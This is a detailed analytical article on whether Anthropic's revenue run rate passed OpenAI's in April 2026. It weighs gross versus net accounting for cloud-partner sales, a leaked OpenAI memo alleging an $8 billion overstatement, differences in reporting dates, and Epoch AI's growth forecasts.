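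Albergotti illustrates the two booking methods with a $1 sale through a cloud partner, of which OpenAI counts 20 cents as revenue and Anthropic counts the whole dollar. Albergotti attributes this to "people familiar with the matter".

The example is accurate but easy to misread. Anthropic keeps about 84 cents of the dollar, but a reader who sees 20 cents next to a dollar might conclude that it also keeps only 20 cents and reports five times what it keeps. Albergotti does note that the companies' percentages vary by partnership, which makes it hard to compare their revenue on the same basis.

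The $8 billion figure has weaker support because it comes from a single "person familiar with the numbers", who said the two methods produce a discrepancy of "up to $8 billion in annualized revenue". Albergotti explains that OpenAI's run rate would rise by that amount if it switched to the gross basis. Anthropic's $30 billion would not change.

If OpenAI added the full $8 billion to its $24 billion, its total would be $32 billion, narrowly ahead of Anthropic's. But $8 billion is a maximum ("up to"), and Albergotti gives no minimum or best estimate. If the real amount was $5 billion, Anthropic was still ahead.

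Albergotti cautiously concludes that "the blurry projections suggest it hasn't quite eclipsed the ChatGPT maker". The headline says more firmly that Anthropic "hasn't yet eclipsed" OpenAI's revenue. Even the cautious version goes slightly beyond the evidence, since a maximum of $8 billion is compatible with either company being ahead.

It is hard to tell whether the real amount was close to the maximum. If Microsoft was keeping 80% of what customers spent on OpenAI's models through Azure, $8 billion of missing revenue would mean that they were spending $10 billion a year. Microsoft's payments to OpenAI in 2025 imply that they spent only about $1.5 billion that year. This spending would have had to grow nearly sevenfold while OpenAI's total revenue less than doubled.

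On the other hand, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) says that OpenAI gave investors a grossed-up run rate of $70 billion in September, compared with $50 billion by its usual method. The difference suggests its partner sales were large by then. Neither piece of evidence dates from April, so $8 billion is possible but unconfirmed.

### Dresser's memo of 12 April

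Dresser was new to her job, and much of her memo was about winning business customers. The Verge obtained it, and other outlets were covering it by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) quotes her calling demand from OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon "frankly staggering". She wrote that the Microsoft partnership had been "foundational to our success" but had also "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". For many of them, that meant Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models from different companies.

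She acknowledged that Anthropic's early focus on programming had given it a foothold among businesses, but she expected that focus to become a weakness as other departments started using AI. She also claimed that a shortage of computing capacity was already making Anthropic's service less reliable, and that the company's message was built on "fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI.

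As part of this attack, she wrote that Anthropic used "accounting treatment that makes revenue look bigger than it is", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI exec reveals new strategy in leaked memo*. Fortune's *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (2026) reports that the alleged overstatement was about $8 billion and came from the generous way Anthropic counts revenue it shares with cloud partners. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* names the partners she meant as Amazon and Google. Subtracting $8 billion from Anthropic's $30 billion leaves $22 billion, less than OpenAI's $24 billion.

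One of Dresser's two reasons for preferring OpenAI's method was that counting the partners' share makes a company look bigger than it is. Investors might well agree, because Anthropic can't spend money that Amazon keeps. But by that reasoning Dresser should also have subtracted payments to Microsoft from OpenAI's $24 billion.

Her other reason was that OpenAI's figures were closer to what the company "would be held to as a public company". This argument is weaker, because US accounting rules don't favor net revenue over gross revenue for public companies, and Anthropic still reported gross revenue when it later filed to go public.

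Harrison Rolfes, who follows both companies for the research firm PitchBook, told Morningstar that they were in an "accounting arms race" and that "neither is reporting on a basis that would survive a Big Four audit". (The Big Four are the largest accounting firms.) His criticism is fair for run rates, which are not part of audited accounts. But it goes too far for gross and net revenue, because OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 existed by then and followed the company's usual method.

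### Was Anthropic's figure $8 billion too high?

Dresser's $8 billion figure for the cloud partners' cut was probably too high, even by her preferred method. It was 27% of Anthropic's announced run rate of $30 billion. Cloud partners supplied about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly $14 billion of that run rate if April was typical. To keep $8 billion, the partners would have needed more than half of those sales. In 2025, Amazon and Google kept about 16%.

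At 16%, the cut comes to about $2.3 billion. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances later told Axios that switching to net revenue would lower the company's total by about 6% to 10%, which is $1.8 billion to $3 billion on $30 billion. This source is also unnamed and may have wanted the effect to look small, but the estimate agrees with the figures from Anthropic's prospectus.

Dresser therefore seems to have overstated the correction by a factor of about three or four. She may have had better information about April than the prospectus averages, especially about sales through Microsoft, which the 16% figure excludes. But Microsoft would have to account for a very large share of Anthropic's partner sales, on much worse terms, to explain the difference.

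Dresser may have arrived at $8 billion by assuming that Anthropic sold about $10 billion a year through its partners and that the partners kept 80% of each sale, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's models. This is a guess, but someone who knew OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and not Anthropic's with Amazon could easily make the mistake of assuming the same split.

### The same number in opposite directions

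| | Albergotti, 10 April | Dresser's memo, 12 April |
|---|---|---|
| Company whose figure changes | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Change | add up to $8 billion | subtract about $8 billion |
| Basis for the comparison | gross | net |
| Resulting run rate for OpenAI | up to $32 billion | $24 billion |
| Resulting run rate for Anthropic | $30 billion | about $22 billion |
| Source of the $8 billion | one unnamed person | OpenAI's chief revenue officer |

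Each correction leaves OpenAI ahead by $2 billion if the full amount is right, which may be why people confused them. But the corrections are alternatives, and applying both would compare OpenAI's gross revenue of $32 billion with Anthropic's net revenue of $22 billion. The April headlines also compared a gross figure with a net one, but in Anthropic's favor.

There is no reason to expect the two amounts to be equal. Albergotti's depends on how much OpenAI sold through its partners and how much those partners kept. Dresser's depends on the same two things for Anthropic, which had different contracts and customers, and mostly different partners.

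There seems to be no public explanation for the match. Axios and Morningstar don't offer one in their accounts of the memo, and Albergotti's article came out before Dresser sent the memo. The match may be a coincidence, since both figures are round numbers. Both could also come from the same calculation at OpenAI. If people there were talking about an "$8 billion difference" between the two methods, one person could have described it to Albergotti as revenue missing from OpenAI's figure, while Dresser described it as excess in Anthropic's. Albergotti's first sentence on the subject mentions only a "discrepancy", which could mean either.

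The memo doesn't corroborate Albergotti's figure, because the two either came from the same calculation, and so count as one source, or came from separate calculations that measure different things.

### Reports that confused the two claims

The clearest confusion is in Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI*, an article on a site for business users of AI. It correctly reports that Dresser thought Anthropic's run rate was overstated by about $8 billion. But it also credits her with arguing that the companies would be roughly equal in size if Anthropic's gross method were applied to OpenAI's cloud revenue, which is much closer to Albergotti's argument. The next sentence goes back to subtracting the overstatement and gives her estimate of Anthropic's comparable run rate as about $22 billion.

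The article has other mistakes. It dates the Sunday memo to 13 April, which was a Monday. It says Anthropic presented the $30 billion figure as the first time it had earned more than OpenAI, but Anthropic's announcement did not mention OpenAI. It also gives Anthropic's latest valuation as $61.5 billion, although investors had valued the company at $380 billion in February.

Smalera (2026), who runs the editorial side of Augment, a company that covers the market in private shares, went less far beyond the reported contents of the memo. In Smalera's account, the memo argued that OpenAI's run rate "meaningfully exceeds" Anthropic's under comparable methods. Axios and Morningstar report no such argument. Subtracting Dresser's $8 billion from Anthropic's figure does give OpenAI a $2 billion lead, but that lead is small, and the $8 billion adjustment was probably much too large.

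Morningstar made another error in reporting the dispute. It wrote that Anthropic had reached "a reported $8 billion" in annual recurring revenue, about a quarter of the figure the company had announced. The writer may have mistaken the alleged overstatement for the total, or used an old figure from 2025.

Several of these articles also use "annual recurring revenue", or ARR, for what Anthropic called a run rate. As Smalera explains, ARR should count only subscriptions and other committed income. Much of Anthropic's revenue is billed by usage, so its $30 billion was not ARR in the strict sense. But this distinction has nothing to do with cloud partners and cannot explain the $8 billion.

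### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic had no immediate comment when Axios reported the memo on 13 April. According to Enterprise DNA, Anthropic later told CNBC that it records gross revenue because it is the principal in these sales and the cloud companies are distribution channels, not resellers. The Enterprise DNA article has mistakes elsewhere, so it would be weak evidence by itself, but this account matches The Information's March report and the later prospectus.

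The reply defends the method but doesn't address the amount. Anthropic could have answered Dresser by publishing its partners' cut, which would probably have shown that her figure was too high. Disclosure would also have revealed something about Anthropic's terms to competitors and to cloud companies negotiating with it. The company was preparing to sell shares and may have preferred to wait for its prospectus.

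### How far to trust the two sources

Dresser had obvious reasons to want a low figure for Anthropic. Both companies were preparing to go public, and investors had just begun to say that OpenAI looked expensive by comparison. Smalera, citing Bloomberg, writes that shareholders could not sell $600 million of OpenAI stock, with bids about 10% below the price in the latest funding round. Buyers with $2 billion ready for Anthropic shares could find almost no sellers.

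Dresser was also writing to her own staff, and sales teams that were losing business to Anthropic would have been glad to hear that its growth was partly an accounting effect. Rolfes, an analyst, called the memo an admission that OpenAI had "an Anthropic problem" in sales to businesses, "dressed up as competitive intelligence". That interpretation fits the rest of the memo, which is mostly about how OpenAI will compete for those customers.

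She could still be right about the direction of the difference. Epoch AI, an independent research group with no shares to sell, also notes in *An update on AI's most important number* that Anthropic's method "inflates Anthropic's reported revenue relative to OpenAI's". But the note gives no amount, and it only compares the two companies, so it doesn't imply that Anthropic's revenue was wrong under the accounting rules.

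Albergotti's source is harder to assess because it is anonymous. Someone who knew how much OpenAI would add to its revenue probably worked for OpenAI or Microsoft, or had seen figures that OpenAI showed to investors. Such people would usually benefit if OpenAI looked larger. But they could also know the number, whereas Dresser was estimating a competitor's finances, presumably without having seen its contracts.

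For this reason, Albergotti's unnamed source is probably more useful than Dresser's signed memo. The best case that OpenAI was still ahead adds the partner sales missing from its $24 billion run rate and leaves Anthropic's $30 billion unchanged. This works only if the missing sales came to at least $6 billion, and the only evidence for that much in April is an "up to" figure from one person.

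## The two companies on the same accounting basis

The companies can be compared on the same basis either by adding what OpenAI's partners kept to OpenAI's run rate or by subtracting what Anthropic's partners kept from Anthropic's.

The comparison starts with the $30 billion Anthropic announced and the $24 billion The Information calculated from OpenAI's monthly figure. The alternative OpenAI figure, $25 billion, is The Information's for the end of February. Three people gave figures for the accounting difference: Albergotti's unnamed source, OpenAI's Denise Dresser, and the source who told Axios that net reporting would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 6% to 10%. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

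| Basis | Source of the correction | Anthropic | OpenAI, starting at 24 | OpenAI, starting at 25 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | none | 30 | 24 | 25 | Anthropic, by 6 or 5 |
| Both gross | Albergotti's source | 30 | up to 32 | up to 33 | OpenAI, by up to 2 or 3 |
| Both net | Dresser's memo | 22 | 24 | 25 | OpenAI, by 2 or 3 |
| Both net | Axios's source | 27.0 to 28.2 | 24 | 25 | Anthropic, by 3.0 to 4.2 or by 2.0 to 3.2 |

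If Albergotti's upper figure is right, OpenAI leads when both companies report gross revenue. If Axios's source is right, Anthropic leads when both report net revenue. Using $25 billion as OpenAI's starting figure changes every gap by $1 billion but not the leader in any row.

Axios's source spoke months after April, by which time Anthropic's run rate was above $65 billion. Using the same percentages for April assumes that the partners' share of sales and their terms had changed little since then.

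### How OpenAI can lead on one basis and Anthropic on the other

Suppose partners keep *x* billion dollars a year from sales of OpenAI's models and *y* billion from sales of Anthropic's. Anthropic's lead is then:

- on the gross basis, 30 − (24 + *x*) = 6 − *x*
- on the net basis, (30 − *y*) − 24 = 6 − *y*

OpenAI leads on the gross basis if *x* is more than 6, and Anthropic leads on the net basis if *y* is less than 6. Both can be true, because *x* depends on OpenAI's contracts and *y* on Anthropic's.

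Microsoft kept about 80% of each sale of OpenAI's models on Azure, while Amazon and Google kept about 16% of each Claude sale. If Microsoft kept $8 billion, which is Albergotti's maximum, Azure customers were spending $10 billion ($8 billion ÷ 0.8). OpenAI's $2 billion share is already included in its $24 billion of revenue, so the other $22 billion came from its own sales.

For Anthropic, suppose that half of the $30 billion came through partners and that they kept 16% of it. The two companies then look like this, in billions of dollars:

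| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay the company directly | 15 | 22 |
| Customers pay through partners | 15 | 10 |
| **Total that customers pay (gross)** | **30** | **32** |
| Partners keep | 2.4 | 8 |
| **Total that the company receives (net)** | **27.6** | **24** |

In this example, customers spend $2 billion more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's, but Anthropic receives $3.6 billion more than OpenAI. Anthropic sells more through partners than OpenAI does, but its partners keep less than a third as much as OpenAI's.

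### The break-even points

Neither ranking needs the full $8 billion. The next table shows what it would take for the companies to draw level.

| | OpenAI at $24 billion | OpenAI at $25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Gross basis:** amount OpenAI must add | $6 billion | $5 billion |
| Azure customers' spending on OpenAI's models, if Microsoft kept 80% | $7.5 billion | $6.25 billion |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | $1.5 billion | $1.25 billion |
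| **Net basis:** share of revenue Anthropic must lose | 20% | about 17% |
| Partners' cut of each sale, if half of sales go through them | 40% | about 33% |

On the gross basis, OpenAI matches Anthropic at three quarters of Albergotti's maximum. Anthropic has more room on the net basis, where it would have to lose 20% of its revenue to fall to $24 billion. The top of the Axios range is a 10% loss, but Dresser's $8 billion is a 27% loss, well over that threshold. With half of sales going through partners, Dresser's figure implies that partners keep about 53 cents of each dollar they sell, compared with 12 to 20 cents on the Axios range.

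### Did OpenAI's partners keep $6 billion?

OpenAI's 2025 accounts suggest much less. Cape Fear Advisors list $303 million from Microsoft, which was 2.3% of OpenAI's revenue. If Microsoft was still supplying 2.3% in April, it was paying OpenAI at a rate of about $0.6 billion a year and keeping about $2.2 billion. OpenAI's gross run rate would then have been a little over $26 billion, clearly behind Anthropic's. To draw level, OpenAI needed Microsoft to be paying it at an annual rate five times the 2025 total. Azure sales probably grew during 2025, so the payments needed to grow less than fivefold from December to April, but that was still a lot for four months.

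Microsoft's revenue provides another check. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, roughly 70% of its AI revenue. In late March, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said the AI business was on track for more than $37 billion a year. If OpenAI's share was also 70% then, the rest of the business was bringing in about $11 billion a year.

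That $11 billion includes Azure customers' spending on OpenAI's models, Microsoft's AI assistants, and the computing Microsoft rents to other AI companies. Albergotti's maximum for the OpenAI spending would take up $10 billion of it, leaving very little for the rest. The break-even point would take up $7.5 billion, or about two thirds, which is possible but seems high.

Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, provide a tighter limit. They work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models the finances of AI and cloud companies. They estimate that more than 80% of Azure's AI business is renting out computing capacity, which leaves less than 20% for everything else, including token sales. Even 20% of Microsoft's whole $37 billion is $7.4 billion. Microsoft's 80% share of that would be $5.9 billion, just short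 of the $6 billion that OpenAI needed.

This limit is generous because the $37 billion probably includes products outside Azure, and it depends on an outside model of Microsoft's business. Albergotti's source may also have counted something besides Azure token sales, such as part of what customers pay for Microsoft's Copilot assistants. But if OpenAI was at $24 billion, a lead for it on the gross basis looks less likely than the "up to $32 billion" in the first table suggests. If OpenAI was at $25 billion, it needed only $5 billion from partner sales, which the limit doesn't rule out.

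### How much Anthropic's partners kept

The evidence on Anthropic is better, and some of it was public before April. On 18 February The Information published an analysis of what Anthropic had paid and expected to pay its cloud partners for selling Claude. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026), the partners' cut was about $360 million for 2025 and was forecast to be $1.9 billion for 2026 and $6.4 billion for 2027. That was roughly a tenth of projected revenue.

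The range that Axios's source later gave had a maximum of a tenth, which would reduce $30 billion to $27 billion. A reader of the February report could therefore have seen in April that Dresser's 27% was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own forecasts.

The estimate for 2025 was close to the figure Reuters later calculated from the prospectus. According to 龙, Reuters found that Amazon and Google kept $351 million. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.585 billion, so Amazon and Google kept 7.7% of it. Applying that percentage to April would lower Anthropic's run rate to about $27.7 billion. The percentage leaves out Microsoft, but Claude's sales through Microsoft were probably small in 2025, since the estimate for all cloud providers was only $9 million higher than Reuters' figure.

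PYMNTS puts the partners' cut for 2024 at about $1.3 million, which is oddly low. Anthropic's revenue that year was $386 million, and 32% of it came through Amazon and Google, so the two would have kept only about 1% of the sales they handled. Either they took a much larger cut in 2025 or the 2024 figure leaves something out, and in both cases it is a poor guide to April 2026.

There is one good reason to think the partners' cut had risen by April. Sources told The Information that Amazon had received roughly half of what remained from Anthropic's sales through Amazon after the cost of running the model. On those terms, a partner keeps more of each dollar of sales as the model gets cheaper to run.

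Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models was 38% in 2025. Half of that is 19 cents per dollar of revenue, close to the 16 cents that Amazon and Google kept on average. For May 2026, Ontiveros and colleagues put the margin in the mid-60s. Half of that is about 32 cents, twice what Amazon and Google kept in 2025.

If every partner kept 32 cents of each dollar of sales in April, and 48% of sales went through partners, Anthropic's revenue would fall about 15%, to about $25.4 billion. That would still be more than OpenAI's if OpenAI's revenue was $24 billion, but nearly the same if it was $25 billion.

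That is probably too pessimistic for Anthropic. The reported half share applied only to Amazon and only to past sales. Ontiveros and colleagues describe a more complicated contract, with a flat fee for computing, a share of revenue, and other terms that depend on how much customers use Claude. Axios's source gave the 6% to 10% range after margins improved, and presumably took the new terms into account. A loss of 8% to 10% seems the best estimate for April, with 15% as a bad case.

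### Deducting OpenAI's payments to Microsoft too

OpenAI's $24 billion still includes the 20% it pays Microsoft, as The Decoder noted. A comparison of what each company keeps after paying its cloud partners has to subtract that payment too.

The calculation is rough. Subtracting the 20% that OpenAI pays Microsoft from revenue of $24 to $25 billion leaves $19.2 to $20 billion. Anthropic has $27.0 to $28.2 billion on the Axios range, a lead of at least $7 billion. Even if Dresser was right about the $8 billion, Anthropic leads by $22 billion to $19.2 billion. Dresser's correction puts OpenAI ahead only if Anthropic's payments to its partners are subtracted and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are not.

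The payments arguably deserve different treatment, because Amazon earns its cut by selling Claude, whereas Microsoft gets its 20% even on subscriptions that OpenAI sells directly. The choice of treatment doesn't change how much cash OpenAI keeps, because Microsoft receives the money either way.

The 20% is also uncertain, since neither company has ever confirmed it, according to Windows Central. We can't check it against the $24.1 billion that Microsoft received from OpenAI, because that total also includes payments for computing and for developing models. But Anthropic leads on the Axios range even without this deduction, so the size of the payment doesn't change who is ahead there.

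### Customers' spending or the companies' income

The gross basis measures how much customers spend on each company's models, whoever books the sale. It suits readers who want to know which models businesses and consumers are paying for.

The net basis shows how much money reaches Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is more useful for judging whether each can pay for its staff, research and computing.

Investors who compare valuation with revenue also need to measure both companies' revenue on the same basis. Adding the full $8 billion, Albergotti's upper figure, to OpenAI's run rate lowers its valuation from about 36 times run rate to about 27 times, the same as Anthropic's in February. At that figure, the accounting difference alone could explain why OpenAI looked more expensive than Anthropic had then.

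The net basis favors Anthropic because it leaves out the cost of running the model. Anthropic pays that cost out of its 84 cents, while Microsoft presumably covered it on Azure, so a dollar of partner revenue was worth more to OpenAI.

If Anthropic had sold Claude on the kind of contract OpenAI had with Microsoft, its partners would have run the model and passed on what was left after their costs and cut. Based on Ontiveros and colleagues' margins, running the model costs roughly 35 to 40 cents per dollar of sales. With the 16-cent cut, the partners would keep 51 to 56 cents. On 48% of the $30 billion run rate, they would keep $7.3 billion to $8.1 billion, leaving Anthropic with a run rate of about $22 billion to $23 billion.

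That is very close to Dresser's figure, and someone at OpenAI may have calculated it this way. This is a guess, because Gizmodo's account of the memo mentions only revenue-sharing agreements with Google and Amazon. If the guess is right, Dresser's $8 billion was a fair estimate of what Anthropic would report under OpenAI's kind of contract, but a bad estimate of its partners' cut.

Anthropic didn't have that kind of contract. It pays for the computing itself, so net reporting would not remove that cost from its revenue. The public terms for Claude on Amazon's Bedrock name Anthropic as the seller, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. Subtracting the computing cost from Anthropic's partner sales also leaves computing costs in both companies' direct sales, so the result doesn't measure what either company had left to spend.

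## Comparing figures from different dates, and Epoch AI's tracking

Even if both companies' revenue is counted the same way, the April comparison used figures from different weeks. Anthropic's run rate was rising by more than $2 billion a week, so a two-week difference in dates could affect the comparison more than all the revenue its cloud partners kept. Epoch AI keeps a dated record of both companies' revenue, and before April it had forecast that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August.

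### The two formulas

OpenAI multiplies its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13 to get a 52-week figure, according to a person with direct knowledge of its finances whom The Information cited in March. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, multiplies its monthly subscription fees by 12, and adds the two results.

In May, Willison quoted a Reuters Breakingviews account of Anthropic's formula, which the columnist Karen Kwok attributed to "a person familiar with the matter". The leak was accurate, as Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, found the same formula in a 10 November amendment to Anthropic's S-1.

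That amendment gave a run rate of about $81 billion "as of October 31", whereas the April announcement gave no date. The amendment also said that holidays can affect the figure, and that it can include fees from customers Anthropic later finds in breach of its usage policies. The calculation uses internal data that nobody outside the company has verified, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The same cautions presumably apply to the $30 billion figure, since the formula that leaked in the spring was the same.

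Under OpenAI's own formula, $2 billion a month may not equal $24 billion a year. If the company took in $2 billion over the 31 days of March, it took in about $1.81 billion per four weeks, for a run rate of $23.5 billion. If it took in $2 billion over four weeks, the run rate is $26 billion. OpenAI didn't say which it meant. A spokesman later told Kate Clark of the Wall Street Journal that the company hadn't intended the monthly figure as a precise run rate, according to a copy of Clark's article in Low's blog post *Anthropic Has Now Surpassed OpenAI In Valuation and Revenue Run Rate* (2026). This weakens the case for preferring $24 billion over $25 billion.

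The formula also makes OpenAI's apparent drop from $25 billion to $24 billion less odd. Because February has exactly 28 days, dividing $25 billion by 13 would give that month's revenue, $1.92 billion. Revenue could then have risen to $2 billion in March. Daily sales would still have fallen by about 6%, because March is three days longer, but rounding could account for most of that decline.

### How much four strong weeks can change

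Suppose customers pay Anthropic $2 billion in usage fees over 28 days and $350 million in monthly subscriptions. (These are invented numbers, since Anthropic did not publish the split in April.) The run rate is:

2 × 13 + 0.35 × 12 = 26 + 4.2 = $30.2 billion

Now suppose usage is 10% higher in those four weeks because several large customers are finishing big programming projects:

2.2 × 13 + 0.35 × 12 = 28.6 + 4.2 = $32.8 billion

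An extra $200 million in sales has added $2.6 billion to the run rate. If usage then returns to normal, so does the run rate, and Anthropic's revenue for the year is only $200 million higher.

A temporary surge probably doesn't explain the $6 billion gap between the April headline figures. If it did, Anthropic's run rate should have fallen or at least stalled afterward, but it had reached $47 billion by May.

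The formula is also biased in the opposite direction, because it understates the current sales of a company growing this fast. A 28-day total reflects the average pace over the period, which is roughly the pace two weeks before it ended. Between early March and early April, Anthropic's run rate grew by about 20% every two weeks. If that growth was smooth, a run rate of $30 billion meant that sales at the end of the period were about $36 billion a year. OpenAI had been growing by about 8% a month, so the same delay made its run rate only about $1 billion too low.

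### Lining up the dates

The April figures are hard to date exactly. Anthropic's revenue had "now surpassed" $30 billion, and OpenAI's had "topped" $25 billion at the end of February. Both figures are minimums, so the companies may have passed them some days earlier.

The table gives rough estimates of both companies' run rates on the same dates, in billions of dollars and on each company's own accounting. The estimates for Anthropic are based on an assumed straight-line rise from $19 billion on 3 March to $30 billion on 6 April. OpenAI has a low path, where its run rate was $24 billion by the end of March, and a high path, where it kept growing by 8% a month from $25 billion.

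| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI, low path | OpenAI, high path | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of March | 19 | 25 | 25 | OpenAI, by 6 |
| 31 March | 28 | 24 | 27 | Anthropic, by 4 or 1 |
| 6 April | 30 | 24 | 27 | Anthropic, by 6 or 3 |

On the high path, the net comparison is almost a tie. Subtracting the 8% to 10% that Anthropic's partners probably kept leaves it with $27.0 billion to $27.6 billion, while OpenAI would have had about $27.4 billion. Using OpenAI's February figure without updating it could therefore have hidden a near tie.

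The high path is probably too high, though. OpenAI's revenue averaged only $1.9 billion a month in the first quarter, and Clark wrote in May that its growth had "by some indications" begun to plateau. A run rate of $24 billion to $26 billion on 6 April seems more realistic, and that range leaves Anthropic narrowly ahead on the net basis.

Later comparisons used figures from dates further apart. In the introduction to Clark's 15 May article, Low compared the $50 billion that Anthropic expected to reach by the end of June with OpenAI's $24 billion from March. Those figures are three months apart, and Anthropic's is a forecast.

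Clark also reported that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 but saw "80-fold growth in annualized revenue and usage in the first quarter". But the run rate had only roughly tripled in that quarter. Tripling every quarter for a year would give 81-fold growth, so the 80-fold figure is presumably the first quarter's growth extended to a full year.

### What Epoch AI records

Epoch AI collects figures on revenue, funding, staff, computing costs and usage for companies that develop their own large AI models. It relies on company statements and press reports, and makes the data free to use. Its revenue table had 30 entries in September 2025 and now has 74.

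*AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) explains that each entry in Epoch AI's data has one date for when the revenue figure applied and another for when the source published it. The April comparison lacked these separate dates. For example, The Information published OpenAI's $25 billion figure on 4 March, but the figure applied to the end of February.

You and colleagues also grade each figure:

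- **Confident** means a primary or official source gave a specific number.
- **Likely** means a credible secondary source did, such as a news report based on insiders.
- **Uncertain** means that the source is less credible or the claim itself is doubtful.

By these rules, Anthropic's $30 billion would be graded "Confident" and OpenAI's $25 billion "Likely". The grade reflects the quality of the source, so a figure with the top grade can still be unsuitable for comparison with another company's.

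The entries also record whether a source gave annual recurring revenue, annualized revenue, or revenue for a completed quarter or year. Epoch AI thinks the first two are probably similar for most AI companies. It sometimes multiplies quarterly revenue by four to get an annual rate.

The documentation has no field for gross or net revenue. Epoch AI warns that companies' accounting practices may differ and that readers shouldn't treat individual data points as completely reliable. It doesn't restate the figures on a common accounting basis.

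Epoch AI's September 2026 entry for OpenAI uses the $50 billion figure from OpenAI's usual method, not the $70 billion that an investor analysis reached by adding the cloud partners' share. That choice makes sense for tracking OpenAI over time, because OpenAI's earlier figures also leave out the partners' share. For a comparison with Anthropic, the $70 billion figure was arguably better, if the investors calculated it correctly.

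The same entry seems to give the wrong publication date, 8 September, for a figure that applied on 30 September. The intended date was probably 8 October, when Mills reported the $50 billion. The error is harmless there, but misdating Anthropic's April figure by a month would make a difference of about $10 billion.

### The forecast of an August crossing

Epoch AI based its forecast on a constant percentage growth rate fitted to each company's figures, starting when the company first reported $1 billion in annualized revenue. Anthropic's revenue had grown about 10-fold a year (90% interval: 8-fold to 12-fold), and OpenAI's had grown 3.4-fold a year (3.3-fold to 3.6-fold). If both trends continued, Anthropic would pass OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion in annualized revenue.

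At the end of 2025, OpenAI's run rate was $21.4 billion and Anthropic's was $9 billion, so OpenAI's was 2.4 times as large. If Anthropic grows 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold, that ratio shrinks by a factor of 2.9 each year. It would reach 1 after about 0.8 years, in October 2026, with both companies at around $57 billion. Epoch AI's date is two months earlier because its trend lines use all the data and don't have to pass through the latest figures. That such a small change moves the date by two months suggests that any single date was rough.

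The 90% interval for the crossing ran from February 2026 to April 2027, but it reflected only statistical noise in the data and did not allow for changes in growth rates. There was weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to about 7-fold a year since July 2025, which would have moved the crossing to December. The companies' own forecasts were lower still, with OpenAI reportedly budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and Anthropic projecting 4-fold or less.

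In its newsletter, Epoch AI called extending recent trends "an aggressive way to forecast revenues". One reader replied that Anthropic would be lucky to match OpenAI by the end of the year.

SaaStr misread the forecast when it gave August as the date under "the most optimistic analyst assessments". August was the forecast's central estimate, and April was well inside its interval.

Anthropic grew faster than the forecast assumed and OpenAI grew more slowly, and both errors brought the crossing forward. If the companies had grown at the fitted rates from their year-end figures, Anthropic would have been at about $16.5 billion on 6 April and OpenAI at about $29.5 billion. Anthropic announced more than $30 billion, which implies almost 100-fold growth if that pace continued for a full year. OpenAI was several billion dollars below its trend. If it had stayed on trend, the two companies would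 have been nearly level on the day of Anthropic's announcement, before any correction for accounting.

Accounting can also move the forecast date. If OpenAI's revenue were a third larger, as it would be with the full $8 billion from Albergotti's source, Anthropic would pass it about three months later at the fitted growth rates. At Anthropic's much faster pace of March 2026, the delay would be only three or four weeks. The accounting dispute therefore mattered a lot on 6 April, but would have mattered less with each week that Anthropic kept growing at that pace.

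### What Epoch AI published after 6 April

On 8 May Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, according to the summary in *The finances of AI*. This comparison is more robust than the one of total revenue, because raising OpenAI's figure by a third brings it to about $8.7 million, still far below Anthropic's.

In a newsletter on 27 August, Josh You and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI described Anthropic as "overtaking its initially larger rival". They put OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion by the end of July. They did not say when Anthropic had passed OpenAI.

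In a footnote, You and Bye put the two companies' combined run rate at around $55 billion at the end of the first quarter. That equals the sum of Anthropic's $30 billion from 6 April and OpenAI's $25 billion from the end of February. If they added these figures, their total mixes different dates. They cautioned that the dates and figures were so uncertain that their calculations "shouldn't be taken literally".

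The two companies' figures for the end of September have well-matched dates. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion on 30 September. OpenAI's was $50 billion on its usual basis, or about $70 billion in the investors' grossed-up version. Anthropic was therefore about $21 billion ahead on the companies' own accounting, but the two were practically level with partner sales counted in full.

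This makes it risky to assume that Anthropic's later growth put it ahead on every basis. It doesn't show that the two companies were level on the gross basis in April, because OpenAI's partner sales had probably grown a lot by then.

### Could run rates settle the question?

Martin Peers of The Information thought investors needed proper financial disclosure, and wrote that the sooner both companies went public, the better. A run rate leaves out costs and doesn't show whether sales will last. Peers still relied heavily on the two run rates to argue that OpenAI was overvalued, though he considered them inadequate.

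In *Anthropic's turbo-growth is only half the AI story*, Kwok writes that run-rate definitions "can be slippery". As a conservative alternative, Kwok doubled Anthropic's actual and expected revenue for the first half of 2026 to get about $31 billion a year. This is well below the $47 billion run rate Anthropic announced in May, and Kwok used the lower figure to question a $900 billion valuation.

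The $31 billion figure is too low as a measure of Anthropic's size in late May because it averages in the much smaller sales of January and February. It is more useful for April, because a half-year average is close to the pace at the middle of the period, which was the start of April. Growth was so fast that the average somewhat overstates the pace at that point, and the pace at the end of March works out at about $28 billion. That matches the estimate in the table above and makes Anthropic's $30 billion for 6 April look about right under the company's own accounting.

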